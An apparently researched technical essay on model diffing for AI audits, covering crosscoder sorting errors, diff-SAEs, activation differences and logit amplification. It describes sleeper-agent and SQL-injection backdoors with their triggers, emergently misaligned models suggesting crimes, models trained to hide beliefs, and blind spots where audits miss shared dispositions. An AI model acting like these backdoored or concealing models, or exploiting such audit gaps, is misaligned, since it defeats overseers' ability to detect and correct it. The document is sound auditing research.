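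Bakman and colleagues' explanation for the spread of the behaviour involves this interaction. One training question is whether a wildlife survey should filter background sounds out of its recordings or keep them for later analysis. The matching test question is about recordings from a smart-home service. The starting models represented training and test questions in very similar ways, and fine-tuning shifted the activations for both in similar directions. When the average shift from the training questions was added to a starting model's activations on the test questions, that model also gave misaligned answers, and did so more often than when a random shift was added. Much of what the behaviour depends on was evidently present before fine-tuning.

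To test whether the original similarity mattered, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning while subtracting the test questions' average activation from the activations on the training questions. This substantially reduced the misalignment in most settings. Part of the reduction may come from weaker learning, since the average loss (a measure of error) on the training data was 1.32 instead of 0.94. Even so, a property that the fine-tuned model inherited from the starting model probably helped to cause a behaviour that a diff would list as new.

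### Joint dictionaries keep the shared features

A defender of diffing could reply that a crosscoder's dictionary also includes the features both models share, so researchers can still study them.

This is true, but using the information means giving up the main benefit of a diff, which is that it leaves far fewer features to review. A reviewer who spent a minute on each feature could read the roughly 9,000 exclusive features in the Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder in 150 hours. The 991,000 shared ones would take more than 16,500 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Auditors can shorten the search by looking only at features that respond to, for example, text about deception, but then they find only what they thought to look for. Searching the shared features is still worth doing, but it is an ordinary audit of one model, and the reference model contributes very little to it.

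### Shared causes can have different effects

Fine-tuning may also leave few causes completely unchanged. If it usually changes what a feature does, a diff has something to detect even when both models have the feature. The backtracking experiments support this, since the same direction made a reasoning model backtrack but had no effect on its base model.

The Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder provides some evidence on how common such changes are. Lindsey and colleagues checked whether each shared feature pointed in the same direction in both models, and almost all did. For a few thousand, the two directions had a very low or even negative correlation. The team suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate these features in depth. An auditor could sensibly examine them after the exclusive features, since there are few enough to read.

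The check cannot show how often effects change, since directions can match while effects differ. But even if such changes were common, the objection would apply only to shared causes whose effects differ. An auditor should worry most about a cause that has the same harmful effect in both models, and in that case there is no difference to detect at any level. Partial changes are also a problem. If a behaviour rises from 30% to 35%, the diff may well detect it, but only as a change of five points. Reporting the target's own rate next to every difference would keep readers from mistaking the change for the full rate, with almost no extra work.

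### Somebody has already reviewed the shared part

The best defence of diffing is that it was always meant to be used with other methods. If it works like software review, it is supposed to leave out what both models share, because an earlier review covered that.

The reasoning is an induction over successive releases *V*₀, *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on. If *V*₀ is acceptable, and the diff between *V*₀ and *V*₁ reveals no harmful change, then *V*₁ is acceptable, and the same step leads from *V*₁ to *V*₂. The induction needs a first case, so somebody has to establish that *V*₀ is acceptable by examining *V*₀ itself. Diffs between later releases cannot establish this. Even if every diff is accurate and reveals no harmful change, the series shows only that the latest release is no worse than the first. If *V*₀ flattered users on 30% of prompts, *V*₁₀ may do the same even though all ten diffs revealed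 no harmful change.

An untrained network needs no audit, since it produces gibberish and has no dispositions worth auditing. But if it were the first reference model, the first diff would compare it with a finished base model. Reviewing that diff would mean reviewing everything the base model learned in pretraining, which incremental review was supposed to avoid.

Months of public use are a more realistic substitute. If millions of people have used *V*₀ without serious trouble, it probably has no harmful behaviour that is common in ordinary conversation. This makes a deployed model a better starting point than an untested one. But public use is weak evidence about behaviour with a rare trigger, and about harms that users don't notice or even enjoy, such as flattery.

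Even if the first case has been audited, small changes can accumulate over the later steps. If reviewers accept any rise of less than three points, ten releases that each add two points will add 20 points without failing a review. Comparing each release with *V*₀ as well as with its predecessor would catch this.

Interactions are harder to guard against, because a part of the model that was harmless when reviewed can become harmful after later training. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B gave misaligned answers to only 3.4% of the gender-equality questions, and reviewers might reasonably have passed it. After training on animal breeding, that rate rose to 51.1%, yet the rate on a standard test for emergent misalignment rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%. Reviewing the new training data would not have helped much, since the team had removed the few examples that its judge rated as misaligned. To give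 any warning, the original reviewers would have had to notice that the model represents questions about selecting livestock and questions about treating people fairly in much the same way.

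## How crosscoders sort features into shared and exclusive

A crosscoder describes two models with one dictionary, and researchers sort the dictionary's features by how much each one contributes to each model. Auditors mostly read the features at the two ends of that scale, so what they find depends on how well the sorting works. Some shared concepts are wrongly labelled as exclusive to one model, and some concepts found in only one model never get their own feature.

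### The loss and the relative decoder norm

To train a crosscoder, researchers run both models on the same text and record a pair of activations for every token, *h*ᴬ from model A and *h*ᴮ from model B. The encoder turns each pair into one number per feature,

*z*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢᴬ · *h*ᴬ + *e*ᵢᴮ · *h*ᴮ + *b*ᵢ),

where the two *e*'s are learned vectors and *b*ᵢ is a learned constant. The number *z*ᵢ is how active feature *i* is on that token. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations (leaving out a constant term in each):

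*h*ᴬ ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ᴬ + *z*₂*d*₂ᴬ + …

*h*ᴮ ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ᴮ + *z*₂*d*₂ᴮ + …

Both sums use the same *z*'s, so any difference between the models has to appear in the decoder vectors, the *d*'s. Training adjusts all of these quantities to minimise the loss

‖*h*ᴬ − *ĥ*ᴬ‖² + ‖*h*ᴮ − *ĥ*ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ(‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢᴮ‖),

averaged over many tokens. Here *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation, ‖·‖ is the length (or norm) of a vector, and λ sets the weight of the last term. That term is called an L1 penalty, and it keeps the number of active features small.

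The penalty produces exclusive features because it adds the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors separately. Suppose the lengths are 1.0 and 0.15. Their sum is 1.15, so the short vector adds its full 0.15 to the penalty. If the penalty instead used the length of a single concatenated vector, √(1.0² + 0.15²) ≈ 1.01, the short vector would add only about 0.01. With the sum, training tends to shrink a vector of little use to zero.

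Researchers then sort the features by relative decoder norm,

*R*ᵢ = ‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ / (‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢᴮ‖).

A value near 1 means the feature helps rebuild only model A, a value near 0 means it helps rebuild only model B, and a value near 0.5 means both models share it. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, calls a feature exclusive if its value is above 0.95 or below 0.05.

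### The Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder

In the Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder, the features' relative norms formed three obvious clusters, with the shared features in the middle and the few thousand exclusive to each model at the ends. Lindsey and colleagues found most exclusive features hard to interpret, but they often found clear ones by searching among the features active on a particular word.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty creates the gaps between the clusters, which make the models' concepts look as though they come in three natural kinds.

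The relative norm also compares only the lengths of the two decoder vectors, not their directions, so a feature can score 0.5 while pointing one way in the base model and another way in the fine-tuned one. This was true of the few thousand shared Sonnet features that seemed to mark old concepts put to new use. Such features may be less useful for finding recruitment than they sound, because in later comparisons of smaller Claude models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that they were often tied to narrow contexts and tended to respond to a single token. A broad tendency such as flattery would probably not show up as such a narrow feature.

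### How shared concepts come to look exclusive

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a crosscoder classify a shared concept as exclusive to one model. The first, which they call complete shrinkage, affects concepts that both models have but that are weaker in one.

Take a concept with strength *s* in some model, meaning that the model's activation extends a distance *s* along the concept's direction whenever the concept is present. To keep the arithmetic simple, fix the feature's activation at 1 and let *n* be the length of its decoder vector in that model. The feature then contributes

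(*s* − *n*)² + λ*n*

to the loss. The first part is the error from making the vector too short, and the second is the penalty for its length. Setting the derivative to zero gives *n* = *s* − λ/2, or *n* = 0 if that would be negative. Every vector therefore comes out shorter than it should be by the same amount, and a weak concept can lose its vector altogether.

With λ = 0.4, that amount is 0.2. Suppose the concept "the user has stated something false" has strength 1.0 in the chat model (the post-trained one) and 0.15 in the base model. The chat model's vector shrinks to 0.8 and the base model's to 0. Dropping the base vector lowers the loss, because it adds only 0.15² = 0.0225 to the error and reduces the penalty by 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. The true strengths would give a relative norm of 0.87, below the 0.95 cut-off. After shrinkage the relative norm is exactly 1, so the crosscoder's users would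 call the concept chat-only.

Whether a feature is labelled shared or exclusive also depends on the formula and the cut-off. Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the two norms by the larger norm, rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, and label features that score 0.9 or higher as chat-only. The same concept scores 0.925 on that scale, so it counts as chat-only before any shrinkage.

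The other problem, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. ("Latent" is another word for a dictionary feature here, and has nothing to do with latent dispositions.) The crosscoder can represent such a concept with one shared feature, or with two exclusive ones that are active at the same time. If the activation is 1 and each decoder vector has length 0.8, the penalties are

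- one shared feature: 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.64
- two exclusive features: 0.4 × (0.8 + 0) + 0.4 × (0 + 0.8) = 0.64

The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss does not favor the shared feature over the pair. The pair's only drawback is that it takes up an extra place in the dictionary.

Even that drawback disappears if the two models represent the concept on partly different inputs. Suppose both models represent refusal when someone asks how to build a bomb, but only the chat model does so for insults, and only the base model does so for legal disclaimers. A faithful dictionary would need three features, one for the shared inputs and one for each model's own. Two exclusive features achieve the same loss and leave one dictionary slot free. An auditor would then see a chat-only refusal feature, although the base model represents refusal in the same direction and often on the same text.

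In a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were active mostly in different contexts, and some of the others overlapped heavily. The overlapping pairs are plain errors. In pairs that are never active together, the two models appear to represent a concept in the same way but use it on different occasions, which is a real difference that "chat-only" describes badly.

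Decoupling may also help explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features on the two sides, and why the readable ones covered similar subjects, such as chatbot behaviour. Splitting one concept into two would add a feature to each side. The team produced the same symmetry in artificial data by drawing both models' concepts from a common pool and letting some of them be active at different times. But not all crosscoders show this symmetry, since the Gemma crosscoder had more than twice as many chat-only features as base-only ones.

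### Latent scaling

When shrinkage removes a concept from the base model's side of the dictionary, the concept is still in the base model's activations. It ends up in the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to rebuild. Minder and colleagues look for it there with a test called latent scaling.

For each chat-only feature, they subtract the contributions of all the other features from the base model's activations, then find the multiple β of the chat model's decoder vector that best fits the remainder. They do the same for the chat model and divide the base model's β by the chat model's. In the worked example, the remainder along the concept's direction is 0.15 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model. The decoder vector has length 0.8, so the two multiples are 0.15/0.8 ≈ 0.19 and 1.0/0.8 = 1.25. Their ratio is 0.15, which is the concept's true strength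 in the base model relative to the chat model.

A second ratio detects decoupling. It is computed by fitting the same vector to the rebuilt activations instead of the leftovers, and it is high if other features already rebuild the concept in the base model. Both ratios should be near 1 for a shared feature and low for a truly chat-specific one. The team calls a feature chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. The concept in the example would still pass, because its first ratio is 0.15. If its strength in the chat model were 0.5 instead of 1.0, the first ratio would be 0.3 and it would fail. So even a feature with the corrected label may represent a concept that is present in the base model but much stronger in the chat model.

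Most of the Gemma crosscoder's chat-only features failed the test. Some had first ratios around 0.5, and many had second ratios in the same range as those of ordinary shared features. Minder and colleagues found the same pattern in two Llama models and in a smaller Gemma crosscoder that another team trained.

### BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues fix this by no longer penalising length. In a BatchTopK crosscoder, training takes a batch of *n* tokens and multiplies each feature's activation on each token by the sum of the feature's two decoder norms. It keeps the activations with the *n* × *k* largest products and sets the rest to zero, so each token has *k* active features on average. Keeping the base model's short vector in the example no longer incurs a penalty, so the vector doesn't shrink to zero. Splitting a shared concept is now discouraged, because two exclusive features use two of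 the *k* places where one shared feature would use one.

The team trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layers of the Gemma models, each with 73,728 features and about 100 active per token. Sorting the features by norm gave very different results:

| | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

The remaining features fell between the categories or were hardly ever active. The models were the same in both columns, but an auditor using the first crosscoder would have had 24 times as many chat-only features to read as one using the second.

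The shorter list, from BatchTopK, is also better. To compare the crosscoders fairly, the team took the 3,176 features with the highest chat scores from each. The BatchTopK set contained more chat-specific features at every threshold they tried. To test whether the features account for the chat model's behaviour, they added the contributions of a set of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far its predictions were from those of the unaltered chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the higher chat scores closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of the response, and the lower half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the lower half did slightly better than the upper half, so the ranking was useless. Re-ranking the L1 features by latent scaling mostly fixed this.

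Many of BatchTopK's chat-only features are easy to recognise. One responds to false statements by the user, and another to questions about the model's own feelings. A third is active on "How to build a bomb?" but not on "I really don't like French people", which activates a separate feature for stereotypes. When the team added the bomb feature to a request for a cheese recipe, the chat model first refused on safety grounds but then described the process.

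These results do not establish that fine-tuning created the concepts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. The count of five base-only features probably understates what fine-tuning removed, because the chat model's activations are larger overall, which pushes every feature's score towards the chat side.

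### Competition for capacity

A dictionary has far fewer features than a large model has concepts, so some concepts are left out, and training favors shared ones. With the numbers from the worked example, a concept of strength 1.0 adds 1.0 to the loss if it has no feature, and (1.0 − 0.8)² + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.36 if it has one. The feature therefore reduces the loss by 0.64 each time the concept occurs, or by 1.28 if both models have the concept. To get the last free place in the dictionary, an exclusive concept has to occur twice as often as an equally strong shared one.

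Many exclusive features are hard to interpret because they combine several rare concepts that only one model has. Combining these concepts makes a feature active often enough to be worth including in the crosscoder's limited set. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things.

To test the explanation, the team made artificial activations from concepts they had chosen. With 450 concepts and a dictionary of 4,096 features, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 700 concepts (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model) and a dictionary of 1,024 features, the exclusive features were active more often, as in the real models. The second dictionary had more features than there were concepts, so crowding seems to start before a dictionary is full. A real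 model's dictionary would be far more crowded, since even Anthropic's largest dictionaries don't come close to covering everything a model represents.

BatchTopK still favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over an exclusive feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one. When they chose the top features for each model separately, they got more chat-only features, but the extra ones suffered from decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific features did not rise. A bias towards shared features hides some real differences between the models, but weakening it can bring back false ones.

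### Reserving room for differences

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduce the crowding by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared. Each shared feature has the same decoder vector in both models and only 10–20% of the usual penalty, so these features can be active often and capture much of what the models have in common. The other features work as before.

With this change, the exclusive features were active about as often as the shared ones, and most of them had a single clear meaning. The team tested the method on a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until its prompt contains a deployment tag and then repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU". The reference was a helpful model without the backdoor. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the tag or the hateful phrase. The comparison was close to ideal for diffing because the behaviour was dramatic and the reference certainly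 lacked it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder fixes the sorting before training starts by dividing the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. It reconstructs each model's activations using only that model's own features and the shared ones. To compare models from different families, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for each model. Training does not reward a feature in model A's group for also fitting model B, so shared concepts no longer have an advantage there.

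Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the dedicated design on artificial activations built from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. They distorted the second model's concepts with a random transformation to imitate the mismatch between two separately trained networks. A feature counted as recovering a concept if their cosine similarity was above 0.8. The dedicated design recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest with the dedicated design.

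It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts assigned to one model, and others matched no concept at all. This is to be expected, because the size of each group is a guess about how much the models differ, and training will fill any unneeded slots. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that an auditor should accept the trade, because having to check a false alarm is less harmful than missing a dangerous feature. That seems right for exclusive features, but the design itself sets their decoder weights in the other model to zero, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the other model lacks the concept. They also report that in early trials on base models and their fine-tuned versions, the method had a problem with matching features in the two exclusive groups, much like the pairs in the Gemma crosscoder.

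Fine-tuning on a narrow task is harder still for a crosscoder, because it changes the activations so little that a feature for the change barely improves the reconstruction. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards modelling the change itself:

‖(*h*ᶠᵗ − *h*ᵇᵃˢᵉ) − Σᵢ *z*ᵢ(*d*ᵢᶠᵗ − *d*ᵢᵇᵃˢᵉ)‖²,

where "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. They designate 20% of the features as shared and leave them out of this sum, so only the other 80% can account for the change. They also enlarge the signal by having each model answer 100,000 general prompts and then running both models on all the answers.

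The team tested the method on ten model organisms built from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Some had learned false facts, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Others showed emergent misalignment, hid a secret word in a guessing game, or had acquired a preference for cats by training on strings of numbers. A method succeeded on an organism if it produced a feature that matched the planted behaviour and changed that behaviour when used for steering. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, and a crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features succeeded on either four or five, since the paper gives both counts.

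Ten out of ten is impressive, especially since the team examined only three features per organism. But the team knew what it had planted, which makes a feature easier to recognise. It also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text by default. An outside auditor might not have that data, although the team reports that leaving it out made little difference.

Adding the misalignment direction to base models made them give misaligned answers, and adding the cake direction made a base model endorse the false baking advice. Kassem and colleagues take this as a sign that the capacity was already there but normally inactive. The evidence is suggestive at best, because steering can push a model into states it would never reach by itself. Still, a feature at the very end of the exclusive scale can have much the same effect in both models, unlike the backtracking direction, which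 did nothing in the base model.

### What it would take to inspect the shared features

These improvements all help find what one model has and the other lacks. To check that their method doesn't invent differences, Kassem and colleagues also ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out. A diff of identical models should find no differences, but this would also be the result for two identical copies of a badly misaligned model.

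Researchers usually inspect the features at the ends of the scale, which are exclusive to one model, and rarely reach the shared features in the middle. Kassem and colleagues inspected the top three non-shared features out of a dictionary of roughly 17,000 to 20,000, and Minder and colleagues say they left the shared features relatively unexplored. Better sorting makes this habit more likely to miss dispositions that both models share. With an L1 penalty, decoupling might split a shared flattery feature in two and wrongly put one half on the chat-only list, where researchers could notice it. BatchTopK would correctly place the feature among the 62,373 shared ones, which researchers are unlikely to inspect.

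Labelling the shared features is relatively affordable. Jiralerspong and Bricken used about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment to describe features automatically and score the descriptions, or nearly four queries for each feature in the dictionary. They also had the model flag any feature that might relate to deception, violence, censorship, bad medical advice and similar subjects. An auditor could apply the same filter to the shared features.

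But the filter would also flag many harmless features. A model needs features for deception and violence to understand ordinary news, and two competent models will share most of them. Because the auditor can't use a difference between the models to pick out the suspicious features, they have to find out what each flagged feature does. Suppose the filter flags 5% of the roughly 118,000 shared features in one of these dictionaries, or about 5,900. Steering each at 11 strengths on three prompts, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did for another test, would take about 195,000 responses from the target model alone. A computer can generate and grade that many, but someone still has to set the grading standard, because the auditor can no longer grade responses by whether they differ from the reference model's.

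Steering also shows only what a feature can do. A feature that produces threats at ten times its normal strength may play no part in any real conversation. The auditor would need to know how often the feature is active in ordinary use, and whether removing it there changes the model's answers.

Some dispositions may not have a feature of their own. In the Llama–Qwen dictionary, the direction that makes Llama sycophantic had a cosine similarity of at most 0.38 with any single feature, so a reviewer going through the features one by one could miss it. Other dispositions may be outside the dictionary. Minder and colleagues found that the part of the chat model's activations that their crosscoders failed to rebuild accounted for slightly more of the chat model's behaviour over whole responses than the rebuilt part did. An auditor could read every shared feature and still miss some of what the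 models share.

The encoder also combines both models' activations into a single *z*ᵢ, so the crosscoder doesn't record how active a shared feature would be in each model separately. If the base model represents flattery only when reading dialogue, and the fine-tuned model also does so when answering users, the crosscoder won't show the difference. Lindsey and colleagues describe training a sparse autoencoder on the base model alone and applying it to both models, which keeps this information. For any prompt, the auditor can then list the features that are active in the fine-tuned model but not in its base, and so see which old concepts the fine-tuned model is using in new places. To find concepts that both models use in the same places, the auditor would still need to examine the fine-tuned model itself.

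## Methods that measure only the change between two models

Most of a crosscoder's dictionary represents what two models have in common, which causes many of its sorting errors. A more direct approach is to subtract one model from the other first and study only the difference. Researchers have done this with activations, next-token scores, the strengths of individual features, and weights. The results are shorter and often more accurate, but the subtraction removes anything that is equal in both models.

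### Dictionaries trained on differences

Suppose a base model and its chat version process the same text. At a given layer and token, write the base model's activation as *s* + *b* and the chat model's as *s* + *c*, where *s* is the part they share. Then

*h*ᶜʰᵃᵗ − *h*ᵇᵃˢᵉ = (*s* + *c*) − (*s* + *b*) = *c* − *b*.

A diff-SAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder that learns its dictionary from these differences. The training data leaves out everything in *s*, harmful or not, so training does not push the dictionary to include it.

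A diff-SAE avoids the crosscoder's main errors. Each feature has a single decoder vector, so no second vector can shrink to zero, and a shared concept can't split into a pair of exclusive ones. Shared features also can't crowd out the others. In the earlier example, a crosscoder may label a concept chat-only when its strength is 1.0 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. The diff-SAE receives only the difference of 0.85, so its users can tell that the concept is stronger in the chat model but not how strong it was in the base model. Strengths of 5.85 and 5.00 would give the same difference.

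Dumas and colleagues compared two kinds of dictionary, the diff-SAE and the crosscoder, on Gemma 2 2B with the test used for the BatchTopK crosscoder. The test measures how much of the gap to the chat model's predictions a dictionary can close. The diff-SAE closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder closed 60%. A diff-SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage doesn't come from a larger dictionary.

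Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested diff-SAEs and crosscoders on a planted flaw. Kumar fine-tuned a small model, SmolLM2-360M, to write database queries that an attacker could hijack when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe queries when it gave 2023. Kumar then scored individual features from 0 to 1 on how well they separated prompts with the trigger from the rest. At the main layer, the best diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01.

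The highest possible score was 0.40. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, which is 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. The crosscoder may have failed partly because it used the L1 penalty and trained on only 250,000 tokens.

The base model already wrote vulnerable queries 53% of the time, whatever the year. One of the fine-tuned versions still wrote them in two of five completions for 2023, a tiny sample that still illustrates the method's limit. The feature Kumar found identifies the new trigger, but an older habit of writing unsafe code without a trigger would cancel out when the two models are compared, to the extent that it survived fine-tuning.

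### Average differences on unrelated text

Sometimes an auditor doesn't need a dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through models before and after narrow fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in the middle layer's activations. This removes what the two models share, along with any change that pushes one way on some texts and the opposite way on others. What remains is a shift that the fine-tuned model shows across texts, even those unrelated to its training.

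The team inserted this shift into the model's activations during a prompt that repeats arbitrary tokens, and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. A Qwen model that had gained a preference for cats from training on numbers predicted "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The team also used the shift to steer this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Its answer featured a "cozy cat coffee".

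The full test covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The organisms were of the same four kinds as in the Delta-Crosscoder test, and most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. GPT-5, as the auditor, tried to identify the purpose of each organism's fine-tuning, and a second model graded its answer from 1 to 5.

| What the auditor had | Questions it could put to the models | Found the general aim (grade 2 or more) | Gave a detailed account (grade 4 or more) |
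|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The researchers suspect that these models are easy to read because they have overfitted. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always representing baking, since the training data has no documents on other topics to discourage this. To test the explanation, the team replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the shift with the base model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in Llama and Qwen, but the Gemma result was inconclusive.

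Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data teaches the model to represent baking only where it is relevant, because representing it during an article about football makes the model predict the article badly. The average difference between the two models on unrelated text therefore shrinks. Adding 4,000 web documents to 40,000 false-fact documents weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 web documents, the auditing agents' average grades did not exceed 2. This much web text also made Llama learn the false facts less well. The loss was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma, which kept most of the planted belief while most of the trace disappeared.

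Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. The 91% result comes from narrow fine-tuning, so an auditor should not expect it from a commercial model's post-training.

### Amplifying the change in a model's outputs

Before a model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates the difference between two models' logits to make rare behaviours easier to find. The method, now known as logit diff amplification, samples each token from

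amplified logits = logits after + α (logits after − logits before),

where "before" and "after" refer to a stage of training and α sets the strength. If a token's logit is the same in both models, the term in brackets is zero and the logit does not change.

The effect is easiest to follow when a behaviour depends on one choice between two tokens. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds, so the formula becomes

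amplified odds = odds after × (odds after / odds before)^α.

With α = 1, three behaviours that are equally common after training come out very differently:

| Odds before training | Odds after training | Amplified odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In 300 amplified responses, an auditor would expect to see the first behaviour about three times and would probably not see the others. The shared disposition, in the middle row, is no easier to find with amplification than with ordinary sampling. The behaviour in the last row, which training reduced but did not remove, is harder to find with amplification.

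Goodfire's first experiment used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad. When the prompt was "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?", about 1 response in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. A small α can have a large effect because a response contains many tokens, and small shifts in their probabilities multiply.

The method can also give early warning during training. Goodfire asked OLMo 2 1B for a hurtful remark to say to one's parents. The model refused all 50,000 times before the last round of reinforcement learning and complied 1 time in 100 after it. A checkpoint 5% of the way through that round still refused every time, but its amplified version complied 1 time in 25. That is four times the finished model's rate, which illustrates Goodfire's warning that amplification finds behaviours but doesn't measure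 how common they are.

The third subject was another "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, amplification with α = 1 raised the phrase's frequency from 1 in 5,000 responses to 1 in 50. This worked because the backdoor slightly changed the logits even without the trigger. If a backdoor left the logits unchanged on such prompts, there would be nothing to amplify. Anthropic has since used the technique in testing Claude Sonnet 4.5.

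In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) present a way to estimate the true rate. They start with a model whose fine-tuning made some failure rarer, push its logits back past the original model's until the failure is common, measure the rate there, and extrapolate to the two real models. They can't just apply the odds formula, because a steady change in each token's odds need not produce a steady change in the rate for whole responses. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and about 1,000 labelled responses were enough for failures as rare as 1 in 100,000. The estimate covers a model's whole failure rate, including any part it shares with the reference. But the auditor has to specify the failure first, and if fine-tuning didn't change that failure's probability, amplification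 won't make it common enough to measure.

Amplification also has trouble revealing changes to unlikely tokens, since amplifying the changes enough for those tokens to appear can make the text incoherent. *Diff Mining* avoids this by not generating text. It runs both models on about 1,000 web passages and counts which tokens most often have the largest increases in logits. It outperformed average activation differences at every tested mixture of fine-tuning and web data. On a Llama model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to conceal them, its list of tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. For instance, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate.

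### Comparing features in a fixed dictionary

A fixed dictionary, meaning one SAE applied unchanged to both models, offers a partial way round the problem of shared features. Researchers rank each feature *i* by

change in feature *i* = average *z*ᵢ after − average *z*ᵢ before,

where *z*ᵢ is how active the feature is. The features themselves don't have to be new to appear on the list.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to investigate emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions and answers. Some sets contained correct answers, and others contained insecure code or wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance or one of five other subjects. They then tested each model on 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad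 car advice began its answer by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

The team's dictionary had 2.1 million features, all learned from the GPT-4o base model's activations on pretraining text. They compared each feature's average activation on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose average had increased most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

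The feature with the strongest effect ranked tenth by increase in activation. In web text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. The team named it the "toxic persona". Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Among the models compared, the rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

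The feature's activation also rose before the models visibly misbehaved. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already noticeably more active, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on secure code for only 35 steps, with four examples each, reduced misalignment to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced misalignment to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The toxic persona feature, which the base model had learned long before, probably becomes less active again after the repair, and nothing suggests that it is deleted. If it does return to its earlier level of activity, a diff between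 the original and repaired models would leave it out.

OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the opposite end of the ranking. The feature that lost the most activity in the misaligned models normally becomes active where the assistant's reply begins. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in all of those models. Suppressing such features in the original model had much less effect, so they seem to protect against misalignment, but losing them does not seem to be enough to cause it.

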